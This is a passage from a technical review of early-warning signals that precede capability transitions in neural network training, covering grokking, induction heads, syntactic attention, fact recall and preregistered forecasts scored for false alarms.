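| Alarm rule | Grokking runs with an alarm | Other runs with an alarm | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5 × baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 × baseline in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Residual above 20 × baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

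Wang and colleagues had chosen the middle rule as a rule of thumb before this test. It raised ten alarms, six of them false. The 95% confidence interval for its lead time is also wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of random starts, the same rule detected none of the networks that grokked.

Someone watching a single run has to choose a threshold for the residual in advance, and no threshold here gave both few misses and few false alarms. The ranking score, which is also reported, could give a much better impression, because the residual correctly ranks a randomly chosen grokking run against a randomly chosen failed run about 93% of the time.

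The weight norm was better than the residual at identifying which runs would grok, but worse at locating the transition within a run. On a pool of 22 runs, the norm ranked grokking runs above the others 98% of the time, while the highest residual in each run did so only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. For timing, Wang and colleagues set both thresholds to give 50% false alarms on one group of runs. On another group, the residual detected three quarters of the grokking runs and the norm detected none.

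### Signals that mark the transition without dating it

Some signals appear even earlier. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo and colleagues (2023) found that slow oscillations of the loss in the first few epochs indicate that a network will grok if trained for long enough. They detect the oscillations with a Fourier transform of the loss curve. They wanted to save time searching for suitable training settings, so the method predicts whether grokking will happen but not when.

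A signal can precede every transition without predicting when the transition will happen. *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (Pandey, 2026) tracked the variance of the attention scores, QKᵀ/√dₖ, which determine how much each position in the input draws on the others. In a thermodynamic analogy, this variance corresponds to specific heat, which peaks at phase transitions. The variance peaked before grokking in all ten runs, by 2,400 epochs on average, but the correlation between the epoch of the peak and the epoch of grokking was close to zero (−0.10). Identifying a peak also requires some hindsight, because the curve might rise again.

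Pandey then built an optimiser that increases weight decay when the variance rises unusually fast. With it, grokking occurred 6% earlier on average, at epoch 4,056 instead of 4,313. Extra weight decay tends to speed up grokking anyway, so Pandey notes that further experiments would have to separate the benefit of using the variance as a signal from the effect of the added weight decay.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) compares the attention patterns of different heads. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking and later fell to 0.88, while accuracy stayed high. This measure takes little compute and requires no labels, but it only describes the stage a network has reached and does not forecast the next one. A related measure, the variation between heads in how widely they spread their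 attention, correlated only moderately with the local learning coefficient, an established measure of the shape of the loss surface.

Several other proposals use spectra, the relative strengths of different directions in a set of weights or activities. Hennick and Corlouer (2026), whom Verma lists among related work, look for early warnings in the spectra of reduced density matrices, a tool from quantum physics. Xu took the ten most recent recorded changes to the attention weights and measured the gap between their second and third strongest directions. The gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs that grokked, and it shrank in only one of 12 runs without weight decay. This is a much better separation than Wang and colleagues achieved, but Xu calculated the decline up to the grokking step, which is known only after grokking has happened.

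A measure that can be computed on every task may still behave differently across tasks. Early in training, a network's weights tend to move mostly along one direction. On modular arithmetic and Dyck, this concentration began to weaken before grokking, but on SCAN it was still increasing when the network grokked. A prediction rule based on the first two tasks would therefore have missed the transition on SCAN.

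### Hindsight in thresholds and controls

None of these measures uses the finished circuit, but most of them use other information from finished runs:

| Measure | Labels required | Origin of the threshold | Behaviour in networks that did not generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between classes | Held-out | One preliminary run, with a baseline at step 3,000 | Not tested |
| Spectral entropy below 0.609 | None | Average value at grokking in ten runs | Fell far below the threshold in an MLP |
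| Commutator defect | Training | Fixed multiple of the first three measurements, and a minimum of 20 | Rose 30 to 50 times on two tasks |
| Residual | Training | Fixed multiple of the run's own baseline | Six false alarms in 12 runs |
| Variance of attention scores | Training | None, as Pandey located the peak afterwards | All ten networks grokked |

The spectral entropy threshold depends most on hindsight, because one can calculate it only from networks that have already grokked on the same task. It was 0.655 on S5, so it doesn't carry over even between small tasks. Truong and colleagues suggest using a short pilot run to find the threshold for a new task, but the pilot would have to grok first, so the threshold would help only with monitoring later runs.

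Thresholds set at fixed multiples of a run's own early values, as in the defect and the residual, avoid this problem. Researchers could apply them unchanged to a task that no network has learned. Xu did roughly this by applying the rule from modular arithmetic to SCAN and Dyck. This is the best evidence that any of these thresholds transfers between tasks, although the alarm was hardly more informative than elapsed training time.

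The choice of negative controls matters as much as the threshold. Many of the controls in these studies differ from the successful runs only in having weight decay turned off, which is the easiest way to stop a network from grokking. But weight decay also changes the norm, the curvature of the loss surface and the spread of the activity, so a measure that distinguishes these controls from the successful runs may only be detecting weight decay. In Verma's 210 runs on modular addition, the boundary between memorising and generalising lay at a weight decay of about 0.016, and nearly all networks grokked at 0.1 or above. Knowing the weight decay would have been enough to predict most of the outcomes.

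Stricter controls keep weight decay on and prevent generalisation in some other way, as with the two polynomials that Xu's networks could not learn. Truong and colleagues' MLP is close to such a control, but its architecture differs from that of the transformers. In both cases the signal appeared even though the networks did not generalise. This evidence comes from only a handful of networks, but it suggests that these measures respond to a reorganisation that can happen with or without generalisation.

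None of these measures can identify a capability that nobody has thought of. In a network that is learning many skills, a change in the entropy, the defect, the variance of attention scores or the total weight norm could come from any of those skills. One can compute the distance ratio and the linear probe separately for each skill, but only after someone has written questions and answers for it.

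## Checkpoint studies: internal changes that precede abilities in language models

Most researchers who study language model training start from a single known ability and search the saved checkpoints for an internal structure that forms before it.

This works only if someone saved checkpoints early enough. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, judged that Pythia was the only public family of models with early enough checkpoints for the transition they studied. The OLMo models come with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but the first of these had already seen 4 billion tokens, by which time the transition was probably over. (A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads, usually a word or part of one.)

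### Induction heads

The transition in question is the formation of *induction heads*. After the sequence A B C A B, the natural guess is C, because C followed B the last time. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this guess together:

1. A *previous-token head* adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of C now contains the information that B came before.
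2. At the second B, the induction head searches for positions whose record matches B. It finds C and raises C's logit.

The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones that never occur together in ordinary text. Researchers can therefore test for it by giving the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it. A head's *prefix-matching score* is how much attention it pays, during the copy, to the token that followed the current one in the original sequence.

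*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) links induction heads to *in-context learning*, meaning that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones. The paper's in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, the score is −0.4. The subtraction removes most of the effect of the model's general language ability and leaves the benefit of the extra context.

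In models with at least two layers, this benefit was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training and around 0.4 after 5 billion. (A benefit of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability.) It then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed while the benefit was rising, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump at the same time. The models also made new mistakes of the kind induction heads would cause. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

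Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. An attention head finds positions by comparing a query with a *key* at each position. In the modified "smeared key" models, each key was a trainable mixture of the keys for the current token and the one before it, so a single layer could work without a separate previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally never develop much in-context learning, developed it with this change, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLP layers also eliminated almost all their in-context learning.

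The evidence is weaker for large models, where Olsson and colleagues had no ablations. They suggest that the underlying change in these models might be learning to combine layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. The one-layer result is evidence against this explanation in small models, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine, but it doesn't rule out the explanation for large ones. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of Yin and Steinhardt (2025), some induction heads later turn into *function vector heads*, which come to contribute most to a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Induction heads may therefore be partly a precursor of that ability rather than its final mechanism.

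Induction heads are a poor early warning of in-context learning because the two appear in the same window of training. The heads could have appeared slightly earlier without Olsson and colleagues noticing, since they had only 15 checkpoints for their large models. They also located the window from changes in the in-context learning score itself.

Previous-token heads are a better candidate because induction heads can't work without the information they provide. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters and found that previous-token heads formed in the third of five training stages. Induction heads formed in the fourth, along with in-context learning. Howe found the same order in public Pythia and OLMo models and used it to make forecasts.

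### Grammar and syntactic attention

The gap between structure and ability is longer in *BERT*, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a sentence. In "the old dog slept", the word "old" depends on "dog", and "dog" depends on "slept". Some of BERT's attention heads learn to specialise in these links. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call this *syntactic attention structure* in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They measured it by choosing the best head for each type of grammatical link and counting how often it pointed to the right word in newspaper text. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers grammatical sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves", to ungrammatical ones, such as "These patients do respect himself".

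The syntactic attention rose abruptly, and the grammar scores rose after it. Both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in all three runs, so they were at most about 10,000 steps, or 1.3 billion tokens, apart in a run planned for a million steps. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures, so they are not an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

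To test whether grammatical ability depends on attention between grammatically linked words, Chen and colleagues trained further models with a penalty on that attention. Neither the jump in attention nor the jump in grammar scores was clearly visible. After 300,000 steps, these models scored 62% on BLiMP, compared with 75% for ordinary models and 50% for guessing. When the penalty was applied only at the start and lifted at different times, grammar scores still rose only after the attention did. These experiments are strong evidence that the ability depends on the attention, because they change how the structure forms rather than damage a finished network.

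The amount of syntactic attention is much less informative than its sudden rise. Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, the amount did not correlate with grammar scores. Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training didn't improve grammar either, and it made the models considerably worse at filling in missing words. A monitor could reasonably treat the rise as a sign that grammatical ability will soon appear, but couldn't use the amount to predict how good that ability will be.

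An alarm based only on the loss could have falsely signalled that the penalised models were learning grammar. Their loss began to drop at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary models, apparently because they had learned another strategy that relied on more distant context.

Chen and colleagues could compute their measure without the final network, but they took the idea from earlier research on finished BERT models and needed text in which the grammatical links were already labelled. The measure is therefore suited to monitoring a new run for a known ability. They also needed later checkpoints to identify a jump, which they defined as the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply.

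### Circuits for recalling facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the length of the plateau can be controlled. They trained a model with 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, birth date, university, degree subject, employer and home city. They then tested it on the same people with differently worded sentences, so that it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

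Before training, one can calculate the loss of a model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about individuals. With 800 possible cities, 200 universities, 100 subjects, 500 companies and about 74,000 dates, this loss is roughly 6.8 nats per fact. The models quickly reached this level and stayed there for a long time before they began to learn who was born where. Doubling the number of people nearly doubled the time they stayed there.

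During the wait, the models formed the attention patterns needed for recall. Such a model first collects the parts of a name at the last name token, then looks up facts about that person in its MLP layers, and finally uses attention to move the requested fact to where it is needed. Until this attention step forms, training can't easily trace an error about a birthplace back to the name, so the model learns facts slowly.

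Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model from scratch with its attention patterns replaced by those from a checkpoint of another run. The later in the plateau the checkpoint came from, the faster the new model learned. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. This shows that the attention patterns improved while the loss was flat. The method requires no prior description of the circuit, but it isn't a practical way to get early warning of an ability, because each measurement requires another training run in which the model acquires that ability.

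The simpler measure is the model's attention to the person's name just before it outputs a fact. This rose throughout the plateau, giving the longest lead of the examples here, although the measure would need a threshold. It also fell at first. Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse for learning than those of an untrained model, because the model attended to the type of fact instead of the name. An observer who expected steady progress from the first step would have misread the early fall.

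The plateau also appears in networks where the attention measure cannot be used. Zucchet and colleagues found the same three phases when they replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism, which passes information along the text step by step. Such a network has no attention to measure, so researchers would have to find another sign of the circuit.

The order and the lead in each case are as follows:

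| Ability | Internal change | Order | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Induction heads | Together | None shown |
| Copying with induction heads | Previous-token heads | Structure first | One stage of training in a small model |
| Grammatical judgements | Syntactic attention | Structure first | At most about 10,000 steps |
| Recall of facts | Attention to names | Structure first | Much of the plateau, which grows with the number of people |

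### Predicting induction heads from the training settings

For induction heads, one can make a fairly good prediction without looking inside the model. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters:

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where U is the number of training steps before the heads begin to form, B is the number of text sequences in each step, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. The size of the model made no significant difference.

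The predictions correlated with the observed times at 0.986, but the formula had been fitted to the same 35 models. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to 28 models and predicted the other seven, it usually accounted for 80 to 90% of the variation. That is still good, though errors for individual models can be large. For the Pythia models, the formula predicts about 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found the heads still absent at 1.07 billion and present at 2.1 billion.

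The formula also assumes that the heads will form. With 16 sequences of 16 tokens, it predicts they will appear after about 9 million tokens, but they had not appeared after a billion. The norm laws for grokking have the same weakness.

Aoyama and colleagues therefore studied separately whether the heads form at all. They generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurs and how often the token after it is the same as last time. In 60 small models, both mattered, but the second mattered more. When recurring tokens made up 10% of the text, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. When it followed 10% of the time, heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. The failed runs are useful negative controls because they differ from the successful ones only in their data.

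It isn't clear how far the formula extends beyond ordinary text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a minimal task in which the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, longer contexts instead made the heads appear after fewer steps. A longer text gives the model more tokens to learn from at each step and more repetition, but makes the relevant earlier token harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the benefits outweigh this difficulty in language modelling but not in artificial retrieval tasks.

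The constants in the formula come from models that already had induction heads, so nobody could have derived it before the first such model existed. For a known structure, the formula is a demanding baseline. It needs only two settings, so an internal measure should improve on it, for example by predicting the differences between random seeds, as Howe set out to do.

### Smooth growth in many heads

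A sudden jump in a model's behaviour can mislead researchers into looking for an equally sudden change inside it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to label an item by finding the matching example in the prompt. For each attention head, they measured how much more attention it paid to the correct label than to the wrong one. The loss suddenly fell almost to zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%, as the induction heads emerged. But many of the heads had developed gradually, and their contributions added up.

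Addition alone can produce a jump. Suppose the wrong label starts with a logit 4 higher than the right one, and eight heads each add an amount to the right label that grows steadily from 0 to 1:

| Contribution of each head | Lead of the right label | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 0.25 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% |

Accuracy is zero until each head is halfway to its final strength, then jumps to 100%. A single head at full strength would raise the probability only to 5%. Searching for one component that changed suddenly at the jump would find nothing, although all eight heads caused it.

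This is encouraging for progress measures, since the heads' total contribution rises steadily long before the answer changes. A measure based only on the strongest head, such as the best prefix-matching score, may miss much of that growth. But the total contribution alone can't predict when the jump will come, just as restricted loss alone couldn't in modular addition. The prediction also requires knowing how large a lead the heads have to overcome.

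The finding doesn't show that every transition is gradual internally. In Olsson and colleagues' models, individual heads changed abruptly relative to the length of the whole training run, although widely spaced checkpoints could make a gradual change look abrupt. Singh and colleagues ran much smaller and more closely controlled experiments, and both gradual and abrupt growth may occur.

### Looking for transitions without naming them first

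In all these studies, the researchers knew which ability they were looking for. Finding unknown transitions is harder because the overall loss averages over many skills. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.0004. Researchers have proposed several methods for detecting such transitions.

The *local learning coefficient* describes how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. Around a minimum of the loss, the weights whose loss is at most ε higher occupy a volume V. As ε shrinks, V is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, and λ is the coefficient.

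With a single weight w and a loss of w², reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows the allowed range of w from ±0.1 to ±0.01. The tolerance shrinks by a factor of 100 and the range by a factor of 10, which is 100 to the power ½, so the exponent λ is ½. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter around the minimum, λ is ¼, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The coefficient is roughly a count of the weights that matter, and a low value means the network could change in many ways without getting worse.

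Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a transformer. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient by taking random steps around each checkpoint, with a pull back towards it, and measuring how much higher the loss was on average at the points they visited than at the checkpoint itself. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum, which a half-trained network has not reached, but they found that the estimates were stable if the pull was strong enough.

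Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off. In their language model, the five stages mostly matched recognisable changes. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and then the two parts of the induction circuit. Other random seeds produced similar stages. This is impressive because the coefficient contains no information about language. But the curve did not show what had changed in each stage, so they used separate measures designed for phrases and induction heads to find out.

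They also found the boundaries by smoothing the curve and looking for where its slope was close to zero, which is easiest when the whole curve is available. Someone watching a live run might notice the coefficient levelling off, but wouldn't know from this which ability would come next, or when. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

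Estimating the coefficient separately for each attention head helps to identify the change. George Wang and co-workers (2025), whose research Barez and colleagues review, did this for a two-layer model. Heads with similar roles had similar curves, even though the researchers had not specified the roles beforehand. The method also led them to a previously unknown circuit for common token sequences with gaps in them. However, it takes a lot of computation, and so far they have demonstrated it only on toy models.

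*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti et al., 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that divides the change in each training example's loss into contributions from different directions of movement in the weights, then groups examples whose contributions follow similar paths. This can reveal an abrupt improvement along one direction even if changes along other directions hide it in the total loss. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its loss along one direction fell suddenly. The ordinary loss curves of such groups were smooth, and grouping examples by those curves instead revealed almost no jumps except very early in training.

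Kangaslahti and colleagues detect changes that are hidden in the overall loss, and a person can often tell from the examples in a group what the model has learned. Of these methods, theirs comes closest to naming a skill that nobody had thought of. But the grouping depends on how the loss changed over training, so it can explain a jump only after the jump has appeared in the examples.

Latent-state models assume that a training run is always in one of a few hidden states, which they infer from measurements recorded throughout training, such as norms and losses. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a *hidden Markov model*, which estimates the typical measurements for each state and how likely the run is to switch from one state to another. A switch marks a possible transition, but a state is only a pattern in the measurements, and researchers still have to interpret it. The switching probabilities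 could in principle support forecasts, but researchers would have to learn them from earlier runs that went through the same states.

Other researchers track *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. Features for individual tokens generally form first, and those for abstract meanings form later. Researchers can partly identify a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but recognising the same feature at another checkpoint is difficult. Barez and colleagues point out that a tool trained to find features at one checkpoint works less well at others, and that features continue to drift after their meaning has settled. An apparently new feature may therefore be an old one that has drifted. A circuit can also move from one set of attention heads to another while the ability stays the same.

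| Method | Detects a change | Identifies it | Predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | Yes, in small transformers | No, researchers match it to known events | Not shown |
| The same coefficient for each head | Yes, in toy models | Partly, by grouping heads with similar roles | Not shown |
| Grouping by loss trajectory | Yes, including changes hidden in the loss | Partly, from the examples in each group | Not shown |
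| Latent-state models | Yes, as possible transitions | No | Not shown |
| Feature tracking | Yes, with a risk of mistaking drift for change | Partly, from the texts that activate a feature | Not shown |

Findings about grokking are not enough to fill the last column. Barez and colleagues note that general-purpose language models have shown behaviour resembling grokking, but they know of no evidence that the quantitative results from grokking carry over directly to pretraining.

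### Retrospective evidence

Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence so far is retrospective. That is a fair description of the studies of grammar and factual recall, which they cite to show that internal changes can precede an ability by a useful margin. In both studies, researchers examined complete runs. They did not set a threshold and then apply it to runs whose outcome was unknown, and neither study reports a false-alarm rate.

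The experiments that suppressed or transplanted attention are stronger evidence than a comparison of two curves, although they are also retrospective. They show that the ability depends on the structure, which is the hardest of Nanda and colleagues' conditions for a progress measure to meet. They don't show how reliably a given amount of structure predicts that the ability will follow, or how soon it will follow.

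The general judgement has exceptions. Barez and colleagues themselves mention attempts to forecast which training texts a model will memorise, though they consider forecasting broader capabilities underdeveloped. Howe published forecasts of induction heads in July 2026, shortly before the survey. These included blind tests, but the models were small and researchers already understood the circuit.

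The missing tests would be hard to run on the existing public checkpoints. Five of the 25 BERT models that Chen and colleagues compared have intermediate checkpoints, but both syntactic attention and grammar scores had already risen by step 20,000. The checkpoints are too far apart to show which rose first, let alone how far in advance an alarm would go off.

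## Forecasts made in advance and scored for false alarms

Few researchers have fixed a warning rule in advance and then scored it on new training runs. Howe has done this most thoroughly, first for grokking and then for induction heads, the attention heads that let a language model continue a repeated sequence.

### From an indicator to a forecast

Howe calls unscored indicators "weather lore, not weather forecasting." A forecast needs a rule fixed in advance, new runs, negative controls, and a cap on its false-alarm rate, which Howe sets at 5%. Lead time counts only if the rule stays within the cap.

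A study of text generation illustrates why lead time needs its own score. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) monitored language models for repetition loops, in which a response repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Researchers usually score such monitors by how well they rank looping responses above healthy ones. A rule that raised an alarm at the length limit scored almost perfectly, because every looping response gets that far, but it could never warn of a loop in advance. De Negri and colleagues instead set each monitor's threshold on one group of responses, so that at most 5% of the healthy ones raised an alarm, then applied it unchanged to another group and checked whether the first alarm came before the loop. Across 27 monitors, the usual score correlated only weakly with how much text each monitor flagged just before a loop (rank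 correlation 0.33).

Some alarms precede an event by luck, so De Negri and colleagues also compared each monitor with random alarms that had the same false-alarm rate. None of six simple rules based on the text or the model's confidence gave early warning much more often than the random alarms did. For a training run, the equivalent baseline is an alarm at a fixed step. That alarm would have done at least as well as Xu's commutator defect.

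Scoring must also count misses. Xu's law for lead times on SCAN leaves out the run that grokked without any alarm, but a forecaster would have to record that run as a failure.

The cap on false alarms matters because most of the capabilities that someone might monitor will not appear in a given run. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 capabilities, 10 of them arrive, and the alarm catches 90% of those:

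| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 495 | 2% |
| 5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, only about 15% of the alarms are correct. If half the runs in an experiment succeeded, 95% of the same rule's alarms would be correct, so a balanced experiment makes a rule look much more useful than it would be in practice.

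Showing that a false-alarm rate is low takes many negative controls. If a rule raises no false alarms in 59 controls, we can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 controls without a false alarm.

A developer might prefer to cap misses instead. Barez and colleagues describe this choice in research on predicting which texts a model will memorise. In that setting, a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute. For dangerous capabilities, both errors can have serious consequences, since a false alarm might halt a large training run unnecessarily.

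Forecasts also need to be tested on many new runs. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with only about 12,000 parameters on modular arithmetic. Changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the order of additions and therefore the rounding, changed whether the network grokked for 49 of 300 seeds. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100. Neither change detectably altered the overall share of networks that grokked. In Ootani's single runs, GPUs had appeared to suppress grokking, but the effect disappeared with more seeds. When the outcome for a seed changes in this way, a forecast based only on the settings and the starting weights must be wrong for one of the two runs, so a forecaster has to look at the run itself.

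### Grokking: where the forecasts worked and failed

Howe's first tests used 466 existing grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on MNIST handwritten digits. Many included interventions that changed when grokking happened, by a factor of up to about 100. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) had added a training objective that encourages a network to represent certain groups of sums alike. Networks grokked sooner when sums were grouped by the correct answer, a + b. Grokking still happened when they were grouped by a − b, but random groups prevented it. Holding the weight norm down made networks grok a median of 8.6 times faster.

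These runs are a demanding test because the interventions break the usual link between the weight norm and grokking. Forecasting worked well under familiar conditions. On MNIST, a forecaster that combined several internal measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the grokking delay, on seeds that Howe had not used to fit it. It raised no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. On new runs, for which Howe had registered predictions in advance, the median lead was 18,000 steps, against a target of 5,200.

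When Howe fitted the combined forecaster only on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions, its lead collapsed. The lead from the weight norm alone fell to zero. The interventions disrupted the measurements that had kept false alarms down. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms when failed networks resembled successful ones.

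Howe combined the advantages of the probe and the weight norm by accepting the probe's alarm only when the norm was in a range that allows grokking. This gave a lead of 12,400 steps and missed no runs. The range came from earlier experiments on the mechanism, not from fitting the forecaster to data. Thresholds that Howe did fit to data failed to transfer between MNIST and modular arithmetic in either direction.

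On modular arithmetic, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate to 5%. The negative controls included networks that had formed the right structure but could not generalise. These networks showed stronger signs of progress than the successful networks showed before grokking, so any threshold low enough to detect the successful networks flagged them too. Restricted loss would probably give false alarms for the same reason on the addition networks trained on wrong labels.

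The most impressive lead time, 34,200 steps on validation runs, came from a probe that needed no labels and measured the relative strengths of different directions in the network. But in Howe's preregistered confirmation test, the probe raised false alarms on new networks with the wrong structure. Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the interventions, not the approach of grokking. This result is a reason to be cautious about the other task-agnostic measures, since hardly any of them have been tested this way.

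### Induction heads in small language models

In *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, the blogger vatsal0 argues that we cannot predict exactly when a capability will appear during a training run, and gives induction heads as an example. Howe's experiments on language models are a counterexample, at least for small models.

Howe watched for the previous-token head, which the induction head needs to work. The training text came from an artificial language in which each token's probability depended on the token before it. Passages recurred at varying distances, so a model could not predict the repeats just by looking back a fixed number of positions.

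Thirty transformers, each with two layers, learned this language with the same settings but different seeds. Howe designed another 15 runs as negative controls in which induction heads could not form. Ten of them trained on text without repeated passages, where induction would not help prediction. The other five had only one layer, and the circuit needs two.

The event occurred when repeating a random sequence improved a model's predictions of it by at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. An improvement of 2 nats means giving the right token about 7.4 times as much probability. The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer, roughly the share of a head's attention that goes to the preceding token, reached 0.10.

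The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before it in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. The order of the alarms across runs almost exactly matched the order in which the ability appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. None of the negative controls set off an alarm.

A threshold on the training loss, which requires no knowledge of the circuit, gave the same correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the signal came 25 steps too late, even though Howe had chosen the threshold in hindsight to get the best result from the loss. The loss was only detecting the change as it happened. Gradual improvement in copying before the jump did not help predict the timing, since its correlation with the date of the event was −0.03.

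Howe then turned the alarm into a dated forecast with *split-conformal calibration*. This method uses the forecasting errors from one group of runs to set an interval wide enough to cover a chosen share of errors in similar new runs, here 90%. With 15 calibration runs, the standard version uses the largest error. The resulting intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs.

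The alarm narrows the forecast considerably. Based on earlier runs alone, an interval covering all 30 events would have to be 1,750 steps wide, almost six times as wide as with the alarm.

For the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule that if the alarm sounds at step t, the event should come between steps t + 825 and t + 1,125. The first test used wider models and text with fewer repetitions, and the second used a new artificial language. The interval contained the event in 10 of 10 runs in the first test and 9 of 10 in the second. The alarm preceded the event in all 20 runs, and none of the six new negative controls set it off. This is a stronger result than the 15 out of 15 because Howe deliberately changed the conditions, and the statistical guarantee behind the intervals holds only for runs like those used for calibration.

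### A language built to cause false alarms

The negative controls were rather easy. In a language where only the current token affects the next one, a model gains nothing by attending to earlier tokens unless passages repeat. The ten controls without repetition therefore never formed the previous-token head, and their highest scores were between 0.036 and 0.061. Howe had predicted that the head would form in them anyway, and reports that this prediction failed.

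Howe therefore built a "trap" language, in which the token before the current one also helps determine the next, so previous-token heads are useful even when nothing repeats. Two earlier languages had failed. One was too hard to learn, so forming the head did not help the models, and the other gave them so much else to learn that induction did not appear before training ended.

In the final version, the original rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs in which induction could not form, between steps 650 and 4,400. The precursor alone was not enough to forecast induction, because it had formed in these models for another purpose.

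The repaired rule raises an alarm only if the previous-token score and an early sign of copying are both high enough at the same evaluation. Howe specified this combination before the test. The rule raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs where induction appeared, it raised the alarm a median of 1,900 steps in advance, and the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which induction appeared.

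The repair has a drawback, because it relies partly on the behaviour that the alarm is supposed to predict. A model that can't form induction heads is unlikely to show much sign of copying, so we would expect the combined rule to raise no alarm in the blocked runs. The behavioural signal was not sufficient by itself, however, because it gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Using it also requires someone to have written a test for the capability that can score partial success.

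None of Howe's 33 negative controls triggered an alarm when the rule suited the language. That is more evidence than almost any other study of training-time warnings offers, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, about nine in ten alarms in the example with 1,000 capabilities would be false.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The fixed delay of about 975 steps held under two changes of conditions, so Howe looked for changes that would break it. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. These gaps of over 2,200 steps are far outside the interval that had worked well in the blind tests. Those tests had apparently succeeded because a wider model and a new language hardly changed the pace of training.

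The proportion was more stable. Across 80 runs, whose event times differed by a factor of three, the alarm came after a median of 84.3% of the time to the event. This gives the rule

event time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time,

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. If the alarm sounds at step 5,000, the ability should appear at about step 5,950, and almost certainly between steps 5,550 and 6,800 if the rule holds. Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, then fixed the interval and tested it at a new learning rate. All five events fell inside it.

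| Test | Change of conditions | Interval after an alarm at step 5,500 | Events inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
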